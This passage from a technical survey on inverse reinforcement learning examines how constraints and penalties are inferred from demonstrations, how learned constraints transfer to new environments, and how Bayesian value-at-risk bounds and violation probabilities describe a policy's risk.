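The same remedy fails for constraints. Take the nominal return and visits to a as the two features, with weights proportional to 1 and −P, and rescale the weights to length 1. As P grows, the weight on the nominal return shrinks towards zero. In the limit, with β = 1, the three routes have returns of −1, 0 and 0. The demonstrator is then indifferent between B and C and still takes the forbidden route on 16% of trips. Enforcing the ban requires a larger β, which, like P, has no upper limit. Under a hard constraint, no amount of nominal reward can compensate for a violation, and no finite ratio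 of weights can express that.

Cumulative constraints with a positive budget are easier in this respect. Gaurav and colleagues note that multiplying the cost function and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint, so they fix the budget in advance and learn only the cost. When the budget is zero, rescaling the cost leaves the constraint unchanged, so there is no size to learn. Encoding the constraint as a penalty adds the penalty's size as an unknown, and its value affects any bound on loss computed from the posterior.

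### Setting the penalty by familiarity

A learner can avoid choosing a penalty by keeping to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, as CoCoRL does, or it can set the penalty's size by a rule. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, which uses a rule. A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state belongs among those the expert visited. The learner then mixes the task reward with a safety penalty of log φ(s), giving the penalty more weight the less familiar the state is. If the weights are φ(s) on the task reward and 1 − φ(s) on the penalty, a state with a task reward of 1 is worth 0.15 at φ = 0.5 and −4.55 at φ = 0.01. The learner computes Q-values from these mixed rewards in the usual way. Training also includes a term that limits the Q-values of unfamiliar states, using a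 matched demonstrated state as the ceiling.

Papadopoulos and Vouros chose this design in reaction to methods that score whole trajectories. If the probability that a trajectory is safe is the product of its steps' probabilities, 200 steps at 0.99 each give only 0.13, and an agent that has made one doubtful move gains little by returning to safety. With a sum, the agent gains from every safe step that follows. This is sensible for limits on a running total, but under a hard constraint, later safe steps do not make up for a violation. SafeQIL also penalises anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is forbidden. In the three-route example, it would penalise cell c simply because the traveller did not go there.

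Each method was trained on 40 human demonstrations of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. The demonstrators incurred no safety cost on any task.

| Task | Cost with no constraint | SafeQIL: reward / cost | VICRL: reward / cost | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 |
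| Press buttons | 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces safety costs compared with methods that infer constraints explicitly. Their figures support this for the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, but VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL gave up less reward on the last two, though its reward there was still below zero. The ranking is uncertain because there were three random seeds and SafeQIL's cost of 70 on the button task had a standard deviation of 73. Neither method came close to matching the demonstrators, who had no violations.

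### Moving the penalty to a new environment

The size of the penalty matters little while the learner acts in the demonstrator's environment, since any size that explains the demonstrator's behaviour also reproduces it there. Yue and colleagues compare two learners in other environments. Inverse reward correction (IRC) looks for a term Δr such that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for r + Δr. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) looks for a cost function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal among those that satisfy the constraint.

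The first comparison concerns data. In their setting the learner can query any state–action pair and receive a sampled next state and an expert action. To estimate the set of valid answers to within an accuracy η, the learners need at most

IRC: about 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴η²) samples

ICRL: about γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶η²) samples

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest reward, and logarithmic factors are left out. The second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9, apart from the difference between σ and R. ICRL has the extra task of estimating, for each action the expert avoids, whether it would have earned more than the expert's own choice. If it would, the action must be forbidden; otherwise the expert had no reason to take it. Near-ties make this harder, and σ grows as the smallest such difference shrinks. Both formulas are upper bounds,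 so they do not prove that ICRL must use more data, although it also learned more slowly in the experiments.

IRC's advantage disappears when the environment changes. In one example, the agent starts at the bottom of a grid two cells wide and five cells tall. A reward of 10 lies at the top of the same column, and a forbidden cell lies halfway up. The discount factor γ is 0.7. The expert steps to the right and goes around the forbidden cell. A correction of −3 on that cell explains the detour, because from the cell below it, going up is worth −3 + 4.9 = 1.9 and going right is worth 2.4. In a second grid, the reward is 20 and the agent sometimes moves at random in four of the cells. Going up is now worth 6.8 and going right 4.0, so an agent with the same correction walks through the forbidden cell.

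Any penalty above 2.5 explains the expert in the first grid, while the second requires one above 5.75. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer 6 to 3. A penalty of 100 would have been safe in both grids, so penalties can work, and the failure comes from the demonstrations not determining their size. Using a cost function as a hard constraint avoids this problem, because any positive cost bans an action, however large the new rewards are. Yue and colleagues prove this for actions that would earn more than the expert's in both environments, but their proof does not cover actions that would earn more only in the new one.

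Hugessen and colleagues argued that their shortcut loses nothing in transfer, since a learner can treat the inferred term as a cost function and fit a new multiplier for the new task. The two papers are compatible, because Yue and colleagues reuse the inferred values unchanged, while Hugessen and colleagues reuse only the pattern of costs. But fitting a new multiplier requires a budget for the new task, and a neural network rarely outputs a cost of exactly zero on permitted states, so someone must decide how small a cost has to be for a state to count as permitted. The procedure also works only if the inferred term penalizes forbidden cells, and a bonus on the detour would have explained the expert's behavior in the grid just as well.

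Yue and colleagues experimented on four 7-by-7 grids, raising the reward at the target from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubling the randomness of movement. IRC learned faster in the original grids but produced unsafe policies in the new ones, where ICRL's costs fell to zero and its rewards approached the expert's. Multiplying the reward by up to 15 is the kind of change most likely to make a fixed penalty fail. A gentler test on a simulated two-legged robot raised rewards by 10% and added noise to the observations. Over three random seeds, IRC again failed to prevent violations, while ICRL did better.

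Cumulative constraints transfer less reliably even when the learner infers an explicit cost. In a grid with a small positive budget, IRC became unsafe once the target reward reached 1.6 times its original value, while ICRL remained safe up to double, the largest increase tested. A change in the dynamics can make both methods unsafe. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the budget is 0.8 and the true cost of entering a cell is 1. An inferred cost of 0.85 is enough to explain why the expert never takes a path through that cell. If the same path later leads into the cell only 90% of the time, the learner estimates its expected cost at 0.765, which is within the budget, although the true expected cost is 0.9.

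### Constraints that depend on the dynamics

An inferred hard constraint can also depend on the dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. For a car approaching a wall, the failure set is the wall. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the tube also includes every position less than 25 metres from the wall.

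They prove that an expert who avoids the failure set and one who avoids the tube have the same optimal policies. A policy that never fails cannot enter the tube, because failure is unavoidable from there, and a policy that stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. Demonstrations of safe driving therefore cannot show which of the two the driver meant to avoid. A second theorem covers an idealised form of constraint inference, with exact optimisation and an expert whose choices are partly random. In this setting, a single round of comparing the states the expert visits with those an unconstrained agent visits recovers exactly the tube.

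The tube depends on the car's dynamics. With brakes twice as strong, the car could stop in 12.5 metres, and the learned constraint would keep it needlessly far from the wall. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it would need 100 metres. A planner that knows about the ice and looks far enough ahead would still be safe, because it would brake in time to stay out of the learned set. A simpler controller that brakes only at the edge of that set would hit the wall. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against using a learned constraint unchanged under different dynamics. This limits the advantage of explicit constraints over penalties, which is clearest when only the rewards change.

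The result means that some hypotheses in a constraint posterior cannot be told apart, however many demonstrations are observed. If trajectories run long enough for every inevitable failure to occur, the wall, the full tube and any set that contains the wall and lies within the tube rule out the same trajectories. These sets have the same likelihood under Scobee and Sastry's formula, so their relative posterior probabilities depend only on the prior. Demonstrations from a vehicle with stronger brakes would narrow the range of possible sets, because that vehicle's tube still contains the wall but extends less far from it. Encoding the constraint as a penalty adds another ambiguity. If every crash passes through 24 doomed states before the wall, a penalty of 100 on the wall gives each trajectory the same undiscounted total as a penalty of 4 on each of the 25 states.

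## How a reward posterior bounds the loss of a policy

The size of a penalty starts to matter when someone asks how badly a policy could do, because a larger penalty means a larger possible loss. For ordinary rewards, Brown and Niekum use posterior samples to calculate a bound on the loss. In their example, a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know how far the robot's policy might fall short of the best policy under the demonstrator's reward, which nobody has written down. The method works for any policy, including one that an engineer wrote by hand.

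### Putting losses on one scale

The policy loss is V*(R) − V(π, R), where V*(R) is the value of the best policy under R. Rescaling the weights changes this loss but not the best policy, so a bound on the loss is meaningful only if the scale of the weights is fixed. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which also excludes a reward that is zero everywhere. Their sampler is a version of PolicyWalk that proposes only weights meeting this condition.

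For the commuter, let the weights be −(1 − b) on minutes and −b on tolls, with b between 0 and 1. The back road takes ten minutes longer but avoids the toll, so its loss is max(0, 10 − 11b), and the motorway's loss is max(0, 11b − 10). The back road can lose at most 10, when only time matters, while the motorway can lose at most 1, when only tolls matter.

For any linear reward of this kind, a policy's loss has an upper limit. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, no feature count can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and neither can the loss. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10. Every reward in the posterior therefore gives a finite loss, however extreme its weights.

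### From samples to a bound

The method has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the reward posterior by MCMC.
2. Compute the policy's loss under each one.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the k-th smallest, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here α is the quantile level of the VaR, and z depends on how confident the user wants to be that the bound is high enough (1.645 for 95% confidence). With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the formula gives 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss.

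Each of the 1,000 independent samples has a 95% chance of falling below the true 0.95-VaR, so the number that do varies from run to run, with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.89. The 950th smallest loss, the natural estimate of the VaR, would therefore be too low about half the time. The 961st smallest is about 95% likely to be at least as large as the true VaR.

Brown and Niekum's formula approximates a binomial distribution by a normal one. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the binomial itself, which gives 94.0% confidence for the 961st loss and first reaches 95% at the 962nd. The number of samples matters more than this choice, because with fewer than 299 even the largest loss is not a 95% confidence bound on the 0.99-VaR. Brown and Niekum kept 495 samples from each chain in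 their grid experiments, so their bound on the 0.99-VaR was the second-largest loss in the sample.

Suppose an observer starts with a uniform prior on b, assumes β = 1, and sees the commuter take the back road once. The 0.95-VaR of always taking the back road is then 2.7, and a run with 1,000 independent samples would typically return a bound of about 2.9. After three such observations, the VaR is 0.7. After ten, it is zero because the posterior probability that the back road is the better route is above 95%.

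The second step takes little computation when rewards are linear, because the same vector of feature counts can be used for all 1,000 samples. Finding the value of the best policy requires planning for each reward, but the sampler has already done that planning to compute the likelihood. To assess another policy, the learner needs only that policy's feature counts and 1,000 dot products. Most of the computation goes into the sampling, which Brown and Niekum name as one of the method's main drawbacks. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces this computation with a sampler that scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems.

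VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the chosen quantile. A policy that loses 2 in the worst 4% of cases can have the same 0.95-VaR as one that loses 9 in those cases. Brown and Niekum note that conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, could replace VaR, and *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) optimises a policy using CVaR. The four steps also work with a posterior inferred from preferences instead of demonstrations.

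### The worst case over all rewards

For comparison, Brown and Niekum derive a bound that needs no posterior. Let μ* be the demonstrator's feature counts and d = μ* − μ(π) the difference between them and the policy's own. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy's loss is w·d. The worst case is the choice of weights that makes w·d as large as possible while their absolute values add up to 1. Shifting weight towards the feature with the largest difference, with the matching sign, never lowers w·d. The worst case therefore puts all the weight on that feature:

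worst-case loss = maxⱼ |dⱼ|

Abbeel and Ng had used the Euclidean length of d as a bound, which is never smaller than the largest single difference. To apply either bound, the learner estimates μ* by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations, so it needs complete trajectories, an optimal demonstrator and enough demonstrations for an accurate average.

If the commuter demonstrates the back road and the policy under review takes the motorway, d is (10, −1) and the worst-case loss is 10. The weights that produce this loss describe a commuter who enjoys every extra minute of driving. A prior under which extra time and tolls never increase reward assigns those weights zero probability, so the motorway can lose at most 1.

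### Tests on grids and roads

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features with unknown weights, and the agent moved in its chosen direction 70% of the time and to one side otherwise. Each demonstration was 100 steps of an optimal policy. A bound counted as accurate if it exceeded the policy's true loss. The worst-case feature-count bound was always accurate, but the VaR bounds were much tighter and nearly always accurate.

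They then repeated the experiment with a policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for which Syed and Schapire had proved a performance guarantee. The guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean.

| Average bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.937 | 0.253 | 0.133 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.143 | 0.294 | 0.154 | 100% |
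| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The discount factor was 0.9, so no policy on these grids could lose more than 10. All three Hoeffding-style bounds exceed that limit and are therefore uninformative. Brown and Niekum calculate that the Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.95-VaR bound from one demonstration.

The Hoeffding-style guarantee needs no prior and holds for every reward of the permitted size, whereas the VaR bound relies on a prior and a model of the demonstrator. The experiment suited both assumptions, since the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, and the learner correctly assumed a near-perfect demonstrator. Under these conditions, a correct 0.95-VaR should exceed the true loss in at least 95% of cases on average. The 98% accuracy therefore suggests that the sampler and the calculation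 work, but it doesn't show how the bound performs when the assumptions are wrong.

Accuracy also depended on the policy being evaluated. Brown and Niekum tested this by replacing the optimal policy's action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, the 0.90-VaR and 0.95-VaR bounds became less accurate as the policy got worse, while the 0.99-VaR bound stayed accurate. With nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for the worst policies.

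The driving experiment had no true reward to compare against, so Brown and Niekum checked whether the bounds ranked three policies sensibly. The learner saw one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but avoided other cars and stayed on the road. All three policies also stayed on the road, but one avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them.

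| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Worst-case feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranked the policies correctly, while the feature-count bound ranked the safe policy last. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the largest differences in feature counts came from lane choice. As a result, the feature-count bound rated the safe driver's preference for the right lane as worse than deliberate collisions. The VaR bound avoided this error because the demonstrator had kept changing lanes while avoiding every car, so the posterior gave little probability to rewards that depend mainly on lanes.

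### Other ways to state the loss

A bound of 0.937 is hard to interpret, since its unit depends on how the learner scales the weights. Trinh and colleagues divide the loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V* − V(π)) / (V* − V(random))

Normalised loss is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one, whatever the scale of the reward. In tests on 5-by-5 grids, the VaR bounds on this loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and were almost always accurate. According to the same study, guaranteeing a normalised loss of 0.1 with 95% confidence would require about 1.6 million demonstrations under Abbeel and Ng's analysis and about 3.7 million under Syed and Schapire's.

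Normalising can make a trivial loss look serious when all policies are nearly equally good. If the motorway is six seconds faster than the back road, a random choice between them loses three seconds on average, so the back road, which loses six, has a normalised loss of 2. Its normalised loss would be the same if the motorway were an hour faster.

Trinh and colleagues also bound a policy's percentage improvement over a baseline that the user already trusts. They need a lower bound for this, so they use the low end of the sorted samples. Their formula divides by the baseline's value, so it makes sense only when that value is positive. The commuter's routes all have negative values, so the formula would give a worse route a positive improvement.

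Brown and Niekum's loss is an average over starting states, so a policy that does badly from one rare starting state may still have a low bound. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a separate bound for each starting state and use these bounds to choose queries.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) turn the same idea into a target in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if its loss is within a tolerance with, say, 90% posterior probability, or equivalently if its 0.9-VaR is within that tolerance. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations a learner needs to reach this target when it chooses queries by their rule. The proof allows for a noisy demonstrator but assumes that the learner knows β.

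The limit is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In the paper's experiment on 10-by-10 grids with β = 4, a variant of the rule reached the same target within 50 demonstrations of a single action each. The theorem shows that the learner will eventually succeed, but in practice the learner has to check the posterior to find out when it has.

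### What the stated confidence covers

The method uses two probabilities that are easy to confuse, especially when both are 0.95. The quantile level α describes uncertainty about the reward. If the model is right, the policy's loss is no larger than the 0.95-VaR with probability at least 0.95. The confidence level describes only the error from estimating that VaR with a finite number of samples. With 100,000 independent samples, the bound would be the 95,113th smallest loss, which is almost exactly the 95% point. That many samples would nearly eliminate the estimation error but would not reduce uncertainty about the reward.

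The formula for k also requires independent samples, but successive MCMC samples tend to resemble each other. Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, show that the error of a quantile estimate must account for this dependence. Suppose 1,000 samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The number of sampled losses below the true VaR then has a standard deviation of about 22 instead of 6.9, so the 961st loss gives roughly 70% confidence instead of 95%. For 95% confidence, the learner would need to use about the 986th.

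Brown and Niekum ran their sampler for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that. This thinning weakens the dependence between samples but doesn't show how much remains. Doss and colleagues describe one way to measure it, by splitting the chain into consecutive batches and comparing the share of losses below the estimated quantile in each. This works only if the chain has explored the whole posterior. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, a chain that stayed near one of the three possible explanations could give similar results in every batch and miss the losses that the other two imply.

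A learner that approximates the posterior faces a similar problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with simulated softmax demonstrators. The methods' 90% intervals for the reward of a state contained the true value 88.8% of the time for the MCMC sampler ValueWalk, 90.1% for QVIRL, the paper's own approximation, and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier approximation. AVRIL ties its reward posterior to a single estimate of the Q-values, and so to a single policy, which removes much of the uncertainty. Sorting 1,000 independent samples from AVRIL's posterior would still produce a "95% confidence" bound, but on the quantile of the wrong distribution.

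VaR depends on the tail of the loss distribution, so it can be inaccurate even when the intervals are well calibrated. Bajgar and colleagues chose policies to do well in the worst 10% of cases. On that measure, scaled so that 0 is random and 100 is optimal under the true reward, the QVIRL policy scored 49.7 and the ValueWalk policy 62.1. They take this as a sign that QVIRL represents the tail less accurately than the mean.

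The prior can also mislead, even when it is uniform, because a uniform prior depends on the units in which time is measured. If the commuter's b is uniform between 0 and 1, the prior probability that the motorway is the better route is 91%. If the learner instead measures time in units of ten minutes, the same uniform prior gives 50%. Two learners who differ only in their units will therefore compute different bounds from the same few mornings. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior throughout and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

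One experiment tested the bounds under a wrong model of the demonstrator, who took a random action 20% of the time. When the learner's confidence parameter β was between 1 and 10, the VaR bounds were accurate and still tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. At 50, the learner treated mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bounds were often below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 was not unusual.

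Brown and Niekum also remove repeated state–action pairs from the data, because very frequent pairs can dominate the likelihood. If the demonstrator is noisy, an action chosen once by mistake then gets the same weight as one chosen ten times in the same state.

Trinh and colleagues found their method fairly robust to noise. They used the bound to decide whether a policy was good enough, and its accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The method wrongly approved policies less than 5% of the time until about 20% were suboptimal.

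Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic theoretical result, proving that even very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Both findings can be true, since the theory covers the most damaging errors and the experiments used particular kinds of noise. Random mistakes partly cancel, but a systematic one, such as always planning too few steps ahead, can favour the same wrong reward in every demonstration. More demonstrations would then narrow the posterior around that reward, and the bound would fall even if the policy's true loss did not.

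## What a bound means when the unknown is a constraint

The four steps that bound a policy's loss also work with a constraint posterior. Each sample is then a forbidden set C, and the loss is the nominal value of the best policy that respects C minus the value of the policy under review. In the three-route example, after one trip by route B, cell a is permitted with probability 0.112. In that case B loses 2, because route A is open. Otherwise B is the best route left and loses nothing. Since 0.112 is more than 0.05, the 0.95-VaR of route B is 2. This is a reasonable measure of what an imitator might give up by copying the traveller.

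### Value at risk under a hard constraint

Route C passes through a cell that is forbidden with probability 0.529. A hard constraint sets no exchange rate between violations and return, so in those cases the loss has no finite value, and neither does the 0.95-VaR. The penalty encoding gives a finite answer by charging a fixed amount for the violation:

| Forbidden cells | Posterior probability | Loss of route C, penalty 10 | Loss of route C, penalty 100 |
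|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.416 | 2 | 2 |
| none | 0.055 | 4 | 4 |
| a and c | 0.472 | 12 | 102 |
| c | 0.056 | 14 | 104 |

The first three rows cover about 94% of the posterior, just short of 95%, so the VaR is 14 with the smaller penalty and 104 with the larger one. The result depends mainly on the assumed penalty. More demonstrations would not help much, since they hardly distinguish one large penalty from another. Brown and Niekum avoid this problem for rewards by fixing the scale of the weights, which caps every possible loss.

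VaR can also exclude a violation completely. Suppose a shortcut is ten minutes faster than the ordinary road and has a 4% posterior probability of being forbidden. In the other 96% of cases it is the best route, so the shortcut's 0.95-VaR is zero, while the ordinary road's is ten minutes. A planner that minimises VaR will take the shortcut even if the penalty for a violation is a million minutes.

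Both failures have the same cause. A route with violation probability v has finite loss in a share 1 − v of the posterior, so its α-VaR is infinite when v exceeds 1 − α and finite otherwise. The α-VaR therefore indicates only whether v exceeds this threshold, and when v is close to it, an estimate from samples may not indicate even that. For the shortcut, the 95% confidence bound from 1,000 independent samples is infinite when 40 or more of the sampled sets forbid it, which happens in about half of all runs, and zero in the other half.

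CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, does reflect the shortcut's violation, but it again depends on the penalty. Violations make up four fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the 0.95-CVaR is 72 minutes with a penalty of 100 and 7,992 with a penalty of 10,000. Under a hard constraint, CVaR is infinite for any policy with a positive violation probability.

### Separate figures for violation and loss

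A learner can avoid the penalty by reporting two figures. The first is the violation probability,

v(π) = Σ_C P(C | D) · P(π enters C at least once)

where the sum runs over all forbidden sets. The second is the loss of return given that the policy is permitted. To find it, the learner keeps only the sets that the policy respects, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the VaR of the loss under them.

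| Route | Violation probability | Possible losses if permitted | 0.95-VaR of the loss if permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.888 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.529 | 2 or 4 | 4 |

Neither figure involves a penalty, and both are finite as long as some set permits the policy. Each is misleading without the other. Route A, for example, has no loss if it is permitted, because it is the fastest route, but it is very probably forbidden. Instead of choosing a penalty, someone has to decide how much violation probability is tolerable. That choice is easier to discuss, because "at most one chance in a hundred" means the same thing whatever the units of the reward.

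Random outcomes complicate the second figure. A policy may break a given constraint on a few trajectories and respect it on the rest, so "permitted" has to mean that the probability of violating that constraint stays within a tolerance. The best policy, which serves as the benchmark, must meet the same tolerance. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, show that this benchmark may be a random choice between two policies, made at the start. They also show that it needs one bit of memory to record whether the trajectory has already left the safe set. Once it has, the policy pursues only the return, because the violation probability counts a trajectory with one violation the same as a trajectory with fifty.

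The violation probability also needs a stated time horizon. Schmid and colleagues note that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero, because small risks at each step accumulate. Uncertainty about the constraint doesn't accumulate this way. A driver with a 1% chance of skidding into a forbidden cell on each journey has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 journeys. If instead there is a 1% chance that the road is forbidden, the chance of any violation in 100 journeys is still 1%, but if the road is forbidden, all 100 journeys violate the constraint. The violation probability for one journey is 1% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

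### Why marginal probabilities are not enough

A map that shows each cell's probability of being forbidden is the most natural summary of a constraint posterior. As with the two doubtful streets, these marginal probabilities do not determine the risk of a route, and over many cells the range of possible risks is much wider. Suppose a route crosses 50 cells, each forbidden with probability 0.01:

| How the prohibitions are related | Violation probability |
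|---|---|
| One rule covers all 50 cells | 0.01 |
| Each cell is forbidden or permitted independently | 0.395 |
| At most one of the cells can be forbidden | 0.5 |

All three cases produce the same map. Given the marginals alone, the risk can be anywhere from 0.01, the largest single marginal, to 0.5, their sum. Neighbouring cells often share a cause, such as a wall or a property line, so treating them as independent will often overstate the risk of a route that crosses a single doubtful area. Assuming independence can also understate the risk. If the learner knows that an obstacle occupies exactly one of two gaps but not which one, a route through both gaps is certain to hit it, but the risk calculated under independence would be 75%.

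Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, define risk over whole trajectories. The probability that a trajectory is safe is the total posterior probability of the constraints it satisfies. They describe an obstacle as a union of boxes with unknown edges and find every combination of edges under which the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved them. These combinations all have the same likelihood, so the posterior is the prior restricted to them. With a uniform prior, the probability that a trajectory is safe is the fraction of these combinations, by volume, under which it is safe. This accounts for correlations between cells because each hypothesis is a complete obstacle.

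In one simulation by Chou and colleagues, a quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain width, after a single demonstration. With a limit of 30 time steps, no plan could satisfy every constraint that was still possible. Their planner averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that drew constraints from the posterior and enforced as many as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only the areas that were certainly forbidden averaged 9.10. The true constraints for this test were drawn from the posterior itself, so the results show the value of reasoning about whole trajectories when the posterior is right, but they don't show how often it is right.

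### An upper bound that adds up

Computing the violation probability exactly takes more work than computing a value. Schmid and colleagues write the safety of a trajectory as a product of ones and zeros, with a one for each step in the safe set, so that a single zero makes the whole product zero. For a fixed policy, the expected product follows from a backward recursion:

S_k(s) = 1[s is permitted] · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π) S_{k+1}(s′)

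Here S_k(s) is the probability of staying safe from step k to the end, starting in state s. At the final step it equals 1 in permitted states and 0 in forbidden ones. The calculation depends on the forbidden set at every step, so assessing one policy against 1,000 sampled sets takes 1,000 backward passes. If outcomes are certain, this takes much less computation, because the learner only has to check whether the route passes through a state in each set.

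The upper bound from Boole's inequality restores the additive form for a constraint posterior too. A trajectory that breaks the constraint contains at least one forbidden step, so

1[at least one violation] ≤ Σ_t 1[s_t is in C]

Averaging both sides over trajectories and over the posterior keeps the inequality. If the policy moves in the same way whichever constraint is the true one, the average on the right separates into two factors for each cell:

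v(π) ≤ Σᵢ qᵢ Nᵢ(π)

where qᵢ is the posterior probability that cell i is forbidden and Nᵢ(π) is the expected number of steps the policy spends there. The right-hand side has the form of a value, with visit counts as undiscounted feature counts and the marginals as weights. The learner can compute the visit counts once and reuse them as the posterior changes. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) names this similarity to the return as the reason why several reinforcement learning methods use the bound.

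For the route through 50 cells, the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, however the prohibitions are related. It is exact if at most one cell can be forbidden and 50 times too high if one rule covers them all. The bound can also reach or exceed 1. A policy that waits for 100 steps in a single cell with q = 0.01 has a bound of 1 and a true risk of 0.01. Replacing the expected number of visits with the probability of visiting the cell at all removes the error from repeated visits, but requires one recursion per cell.

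Planners often turn the bound into a risk budget. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces the limit on joint risk with a separate limit for each constraint, and these add up to no more than the original limit. With a budget of 0.05 spread evenly over 50 cells, no cell may have a risk above 0.001. An uneven split could allow 0.04 for one unavoidable cell and about 0.0002 for each of the others. Either way, the planner rejects the route with 50 marginals of 0.01, even if one rule covers all the cells and the true risk is a fifth of the budget. Similar caution appeared in the actor-critic paper's experiments, where policies trained on the bound were considerably safer than required. Schmid and colleagues add that the bound loosens over long horizons.

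Information about overlaps can tighten the bound. One standard refinement subtracts, for each pair of consecutive cells on the route, the probability that both are forbidden. If one rule covers all 50 cells, this gives 0.5 − 49 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is exact. If the cells are independent, it gives 0.495, barely below the original 0.5. The pair probabilities are easy to estimate from BICRL's samples, but a method that stores only marginals does not have them. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016), on voltage limits in electricity networks, also corrects for double counting. When the overlap is unknown, it uses Fréchet's inequality, by which two events with probabilities p and q must overlap with probability at least p + q − 1. For two cells at 0.01 this lower bound is negative, so the inequality helps only when violations are already likely.

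A learner that has complete sampled sets can estimate the violation probability as the share of samples that the policy violates. The confidence calculation is simpler than for VaR because it concerns a proportion. If a route violates none of 1,000 independent samples, its violation probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 samples without a violation, and more with MCMC. The additive bound can help with such small risks if the learner can calculate the marginals precisely by other means.

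### Where no demonstration went

All these figures depend on the prior, and in parts of the environment that the demonstrator had no reason to visit, they depend on almost nothing else. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, work out the simplest case, in which there is at most one constraint and the learner knows which one it would be. Let p be its prior probability and let Φ be the chance that an unconstrained demonstrator would respect it by coincidence on one journey. After N journeys without a violation, Bayes' theorem gives

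P(constraint | N journeys) = p / (p + (1 − p)Φᴺ)

Take p = 0.01 and N = 100. If an unconstrained demonstrator would enter the cell on one journey in ten, the posterior probability of a ban is 0.997. If the demonstrator would enter it on one journey in a hundred, the probability is 0.027. If the demonstrator would never enter it, Φ is 1 and the probability stays at 0.01, however many journeys the learner observes. Stocking and colleagues point out that calculating the probabilities of all possible constraints soon becomes intractable.

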